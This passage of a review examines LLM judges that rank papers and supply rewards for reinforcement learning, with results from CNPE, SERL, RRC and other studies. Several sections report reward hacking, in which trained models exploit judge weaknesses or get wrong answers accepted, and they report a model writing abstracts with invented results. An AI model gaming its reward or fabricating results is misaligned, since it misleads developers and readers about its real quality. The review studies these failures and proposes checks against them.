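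Citations were easier to predict than review scores in every group. The two were also weakly correlated, at 0.15 among accepted ICLR papers, so a judge that predicts one well may predict the other poorly.

CNPE's pairwise accuracy of 64.5% is about 5 points higher than the simple model's on ICLR, but the two were tested on papers from different years. A fair estimate of what CNPE's written comparisons add would require running the simple model on CNPE's 634 test papers, and Zheng and colleagues didn't include that baseline.

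On 200 papers from ICLR 2024, the simple model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the average review score, compared with 0.16 for AIScientist's reviewer. Human reviewers agreed with one another more closely than this. A single human review had a correlation of 0.41 with the average of the other reviews of the same paper, and 0.50 across all the ICLR data.

### Ranking papers without training

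Untrained models can also produce useful rankings if they make enough comparisons. *From Replication to Redesign* describes a test in which GPT-4o mini compared random pairs among 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions, reading the text of each paper. The researchers then accepted the top-ranked papers, up to the number the conference had accepted. The table shows how often the accepted papers had been cited.

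| Selection method | Mean citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, comparing | 20.0 |
| ICLR's human decisions | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, comparing, same share of each research area as ICLR | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, scoring | 11.4 |
| Random | 8.6 |

Scoring did poorly because the model gave most papers a 6 or a 7. The ranking improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, and more slowly after that. The full run used 3 million comparisons and cost about $1,350.

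The result is impressive in one respect, because papers accepted by humans get attention for being accepted, which put the papers that only the model chose at a disadvantage. But citations also reflect fashion and reputation, and the model gained about one citation per paper by choosing more papers from highly cited areas.

The model's choices agreed with ICLR's much less than with later citations. It accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR accepted. The researchers call this roughly on a par with two human committees at NeurIPS 2021, which agreed on 48%. But ICLR accepts a larger share of its submissions than NeurIPS, so random choices would have matched 31%. The model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.14, less than half that of the human committees. Zheng and colleagues got similar values of 0.13 to 0.17 when they ran the method on ICLR 2025 with three other models.

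CNPE's kappa of 0.35 suggests that training helps, but a stronger untrained model might make up much of the difference. CNPE's AUC was 0.741, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the untrained models in its own test. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers* reports an AUC of 0.708 for GPT-5-mini on a different sample from the same conference, 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers, using 40 comparisons per paper and up to ten pages of each paper. The gap between GPT-5-mini and CNPE is small enough to be due to chance.

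### Biases in the ranking

GPT-4o mini strongly favoured applied work. It accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with ICLR's 32%, and 51% of papers on societal considerations, compared with 30%. It accepted only 12% of papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%. For optimisation, the figures were 12% and 31%.

The researchers suggest that the model's training text may contain more practical material, or that the model may not follow difficult mathematics. The prompt may also contribute, because it lists practical implications among the five things to consider. CNPE uses almost the same prompt and is given only abstracts, so it can't check proofs.

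At all the conferences studied, the papers GPT-4o mini ranked highest were also less novel in topic than those human reviewers chose for the top categories. The researchers measured a paper's novelty by how much its abstract differed from the most similar one at the same conference.

The model's choices also came from fewer institutions. At ICLR 2024, ten institutions supplied 37.2% of its top papers and 26.7% of the human reviewers' top papers. At ICLR 2023, the figures were 43.8% and 27.0%. The prompt has no field for authors' names, so the model may be responding to features of the work that are more common at large institutions, such as expensive experiments.

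### Does training remove these biases or copy them?

Training on reviewers' scores should weaken biases that the reviewers don't share. If reviewers often score a theory paper above an applied one, a judge that always prefers the applied paper loses the reward on those pairs. The judge may then learn the opposite shortcut and favour theory papers because reviewers accept so many of them. CNPE's random pairs mix topics, so they allow both effects. Its pairs of similar papers teach the judge little about which topic to prefer.

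Training would reward the judge for reproducing biases that the reviewers share, such as undervaluing unfamiliar topics. Zheng and colleagues warn that CNPE's standards may disadvantage unconventional research and communities with few resources, but they don't measure its preferences by topic, novelty or institution.

Tong and colleagues train their judge on citations but compare only papers from the same subfield, so the training never rewards it for preferring robotics to learning theory. This keeps the judge from learning to favor highly cited fields, but it doesn't correct any preference the original model already had.

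Developers could test this by ranking the same papers with the judge before and after training, then comparing each ranking's acceptance rates by area with the reviewers' rates. A match would show that the judge agrees with the reviewers about areas, but not that either is fair.

### Sending extra reviewers to borderline papers

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers* proposes sending extra reviews to papers near the acceptance line, while leaving all acceptance decisions to people. Conferences often have more reviewers than they need to give each paper the minimum number of reviews, but organisers usually don't know which papers are borderline until the reviews arrive. A model would rank the papers before review, and those in a middle band would get the extra reviews.

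The paper estimates the benefit for a conference with 30,000 submissions and enough spare reviewers for 30% of them. In a test on 1,000 ICLR 2025 papers, 41% of the papers that GPT-5-mini placed in this middle band were also in the human one, compared with 30% for a random choice. At the larger conference, 3,690 of the 9,000 extra reviews would therefore go to borderline papers instead of 2,700. The researchers estimate that a review is 2.4 percentage points more likely to change the decision on a borderline paper than on another paper. The expected number of improved decisions is:

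(3,690 − 2,700) × 0.024 ≈ 24

Running the ranking would cost about $1,800 with a bulk discount, or $75 per improved decision.

The estimate of 2.4 points is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.5 points, or 3 to 45 decisions. The researchers obtained it by removing one review at a time and checking whether a statistical model then predicted a different decision. This measures how often a review changes the outcome, but not whether the change is an improvement. A conference could measure the effect of an extra review more directly by assigning extra reviews at random.

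The proposal reduces the harm from a biased ranking because people decide which papers to accept, and they don't see the model's ranking. But bias would still affect which papers get extra reviews. If the model underrates learning theory as much as GPT-4o mini did, many borderline theory papers would rank among the clear rejections and miss the extra review. The proposal also recommends assigning some extra reviews at random, mainly so that an additional reviewer doesn't reveal that a paper is borderline. This would give some of those theory papers another chance.

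## What happens when the judge's rankings are used to train another model?

A trained judge can supply the rewards for a second model, which learns to write answers that win comparisons. This training has improved models' performance on tests with known answers. But some models have learned to win without writing better answers, and a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't reliably predict whether a model trained with it will improve or just learn to win.

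### Win rate as a reward

The writing model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the judge, whose parameters stay fixed, compares every answer with every other. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won:

R<sub>i</sub> = (wins of answer *i*) / (*G* − 1)

*G* is the number of answers. GRPO, the method that trains CNPE's judge, then makes answers with above-average win rates more probable. This doesn't require a Bradley–Terry model, because every answer is compared with the same opponents.

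Suppose the model writes four answers, A, B, C and D, and the judge compares each pair, giving six verdicts. A beats the other three in both of the following cases. In the first, B beats C and D, and C beats D. In the second, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B.

| Answer | Consistent: wins | Reward | Advantage | Cycle: wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
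| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The cycle gives B, C and D the same reward, so training still favours A but treats the other three alike.

The average reward is 0.5 in both cases because every comparison produces exactly one win and one loss. Even if training made all four answers much better, their win rates against one another would still average 0.5. The rewards therefore show which answer in a group is better, but not whether the model is improving. To track progress, Liu and colleagues compared their model's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

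Win rates also force the judge to find differences, even between eight equally bad answers. The answers can't all have the same win rate, because each would need 3.5 wins, so every prompt affects the writing model. The most even possible result is that four answers win four comparisons each and the other four win three. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this nearly arbitrary split into advantages of +1 and −1, which have slightly more total weight than the advantages from a perfectly clear ranking.

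The judge and the writing model can be the same model. In Ou, Zheng and colleagues' *SERL* (2026), Qwen3-8B writes four answers and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. To keep the model from winning by writing more, a comparison counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and shorter winners get a larger reward. The model is also rewarded for verdicts that agree with its own overall ranking of the four answers, which encourages consistent but not necessarily accurate judging. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general questions whose answers are judged by a language model, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

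### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge to train models called Scientific Thinker, which propose research ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 papers, and the judge predicted which idea in each pair would get more citations if both appeared at the same time.

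The researchers then compared each trained model's ideas with its ideas from before training. The table shows how often the trained model won on 200 papers from the same months as the training papers and on 200 later papers.

| Writing model | Judge used in training | Same months | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | Same judge before its training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
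| 4 billion parameters | Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |

If training had changed nothing, the win rate would be about 50%. Training with an untrained judge raised the larger model's win rate to 73.0%. Training the judge on citations added another 8.5 points, or 12.5 points on later papers. The larger Scientific Thinker beat GPT-5.2 in 61.0% of comparisons and GLM-5 in 58.5%, but beat Gemini 3 Pro in 43.0%. Before training, it had won between 20.5% and 37.5% of comparisons against these three models.

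A majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided all these comparisons, using the same instructions as the judge in training. No people compared the ideas or carried them out. The panel did pick the more cited paper in 84.4% of SciJudgeBench pairs, so it can judge real abstracts reasonably well.

However, a model can invent the results it reports in an abstract, whereas a real abstract describes finished work. In one of the paper's examples, Scientific Thinker's abstract reports improvements in mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving from experiments that nobody had run, and the untrained model's abstract also invents results. Rewarding abstracts that look likely to be cited may encourage more impressive made-up results as well as better ideas, and the panel's votes can't separate the two.

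### Comparing within the group or with fixed answers

Instead of using win rates as rewards, some systems compare each new answer with one reference answer and use the judge's probability that the new one is better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this wastes much of the judge's ability. When a judge reasons before its verdict, its probability is often close to 0 or 1 by the time it names a winner, so it barely reflects how much better one answer is.

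RRC (Ranking-based Reward Construction) bases rewards only on wins, in one of two ways. The first compares the answers in a group with one another, as in the example above. The second compares each answer with a set of fixed answers, called anchors, from a reference model that doesn't change during training. An answer that beats six of eight anchors gets twice the reward of one that beats three.

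In either version, the researchers can have the judge compare each pair eight times and take the majority verdict. For comparisons within the group, they combine this voting with a step that removes cycles by approximating Kemeny's ranking, so their results don't show how much the voting and the cycle removal each contribute.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with judges of the same size. The first two benchmarks use language models as judges. MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 have known answers.

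| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
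| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Rewards based on wins did better than the judge's probabilities on every benchmark. The mathematics results are the most convincing, because a model can't raise that score just by writing answers that a judge prefers. With anchors and voting, the model solved 49 more of the 500 problems than before training. On general knowledge, the other rewards made the model worse, while RRC kept it about the same or improved it by up to 1.9 points.

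Anchors also provide a fixed standard, which win rates within a group do not, so the average reward can rise as the model improves. But once the model beats every anchor every time, all its answers earn the same reward, and training can no longer favor better answers over worse ones. Developers would then need stronger anchors.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring eight answers takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. At 28 comparisons per prompt, one pass through Scientific Thinker's 4,000 prompts takes 112,000 comparisons, about 11 times as many as CNPE uses to rank the whole ICLR test set. With eight votes per pair, each prompt would take 224 judgements.

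Comparing each answer with a set of anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair in the group only when the group is large or the anchors are few. With eight anchors, a group of eight answers takes 64 comparisons instead of 28, while a group of 64 takes 512 instead of 2,016. For a group of eight, anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are three or fewer, but Wang and colleagues recommend about 8 to 16. Developers can also replace the full set of comparisons with a tournament inside the group, as *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does.

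### A controlled test of judges in training

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. They trained small judges on labels from gpt-oss-120b, and these judges supplied the rewards for three writing models. They then had gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, score the writing models' answers to new prompts. If a small judge's scores rose while the reference judge's fell, the writing model was reward hacking, which means earning higher rewards without doing the intended task better.

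Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge before being used to train any writing model, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows which judges gave the resulting writing models high scores.

| Judge | Agreement | High scores from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, immediate score | 87.8 | Training judge only |
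| 14 billion, immediate score, given criteria by the reference judge | 89.7 | Training judge only |
| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Training judge only |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Training judge only |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge first | 85.9 | Both |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge first | 89.3 | Both |

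A judge's agreement hardly predicted how well it worked for training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement produced models that the reference judge also rated highly. Using larger judges that scored immediately only delayed reward hacking, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it.

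The apparent successes were also misleading. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the model consistently exploited weaknesses in the judges instead of writing better answers. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a separate benchmark. On that benchmark, the model won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against a baseline and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The reference judge still didn't detect the problem after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times.

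Training on comparisons between answers did not prevent reward hacking. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on win rates within each group. A judge that gave its verdict immediately had an accuracy of 90.0% and led to obvious reward hacking. A judge that reasoned first had an accuracy of 94.8%, and the model trained with it scored 86.2% on a set of hard prompts, almost as high as OpenAI's o3. But that model had also learned to produce outputs that judges rated highly without being better. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores, so the researchers didn't run larger experiments.

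### Is a more accurate judge a better trainer?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that less accurate judgements can sometimes train a better model. Their judges checked one answer at a time to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false marks in all four settings tested. Training on the ratings still produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, though the average gain was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

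Ties help explain this. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and training can't favour any of the six over the others. Ratings produced fewer ties than true/false marks in every setting. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons, so finer distinctions may help only if the judge is good enough to make them.

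The same paper found that asking for a verdict before the explanation usually trained better models than asking for the explanation first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict. They used general-purpose models that they hadn't trained to reason about answers, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the success of reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' test.

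*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why some errors matter more than others. In its simplest case, training pushes each answer up or down by the answer's current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its score minus the average. An error therefore has little effect if the model almost never writes the answer, or if a bad answer gets the wrong score but still scores below average.

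Some of the judge's errors help training. Suppose a model writes a mediocre answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and a worthless one 39% of the time. An accurate judge gives these answers rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, so the average reward is 0.31.

- The push towards the mediocre answer is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.31) = 0.114.
- The push towards the excellent answer is 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.007.

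The mediocre answer gains about 16 times as fast as the excellent one, and the model can get stuck on it for a long time. If the judge wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, the average would fall to 0.01. Training would then push slightly against the mediocre answer and towards the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model with a single prompt. They also designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar mismatch: training with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters produced a better model than training with one of 8 billion.

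In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%. Yet no combination raised the model's accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could have improved more than it did with the judges.

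### Checks before and during training

Developers should first test the judge on answers from the model it will train, because errors on other answers may never affect training. They should also check that its rankings of these answers are stable, since an inconsistent judge would mostly reward chance differences.

In the next test, the judge chooses the best of several answers, and people or a different evaluator grade its choices. Hong and colleagues ran their knockout tournament for creative writing because it takes less compute than training a separate model with each judge. The tournament tests the kind of comparison that would set the rewards in training, but the writing model never changes, so it can't learn the judge's weaknesses.

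No test before training can rule out reward hacking. Wang tried to use measurements taken before training to predict how badly three new judges would be fooled, but the results were inconclusive. So throughout training, developers also need to track a measure of quality that plays no part in the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used hidden correct answers for this. A model judged its own answers to mathematics problems, which it had to solve without writing out its reasoning. Training on these judgements raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, which would have looked like success if Zhou had tracked only the reward, but accuracy was still about 20%.

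Adding more judges is a weak safeguard because they can miss the same errors. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making a single judge commit to its own solution before judging reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%, but this works only for questions with one correct answer.

If a reliable test exists, developers can let it override the judge. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train programming models with a reward of 1 for code that passes its tests. The model also compares its failed attempts with one another, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. The comparisons can therefore rank failures against one another but never above a success. The method raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real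 software problems, by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

Research ideas have no such test. Researchers could compare the ideas without knowing which model wrote them. Developers could then stop training if the model's ideas kept winning more often against fixed anchors according to the judge, but not according to the researchers. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of the ideas, which would also show whether they produce the results promised in their abstracts.
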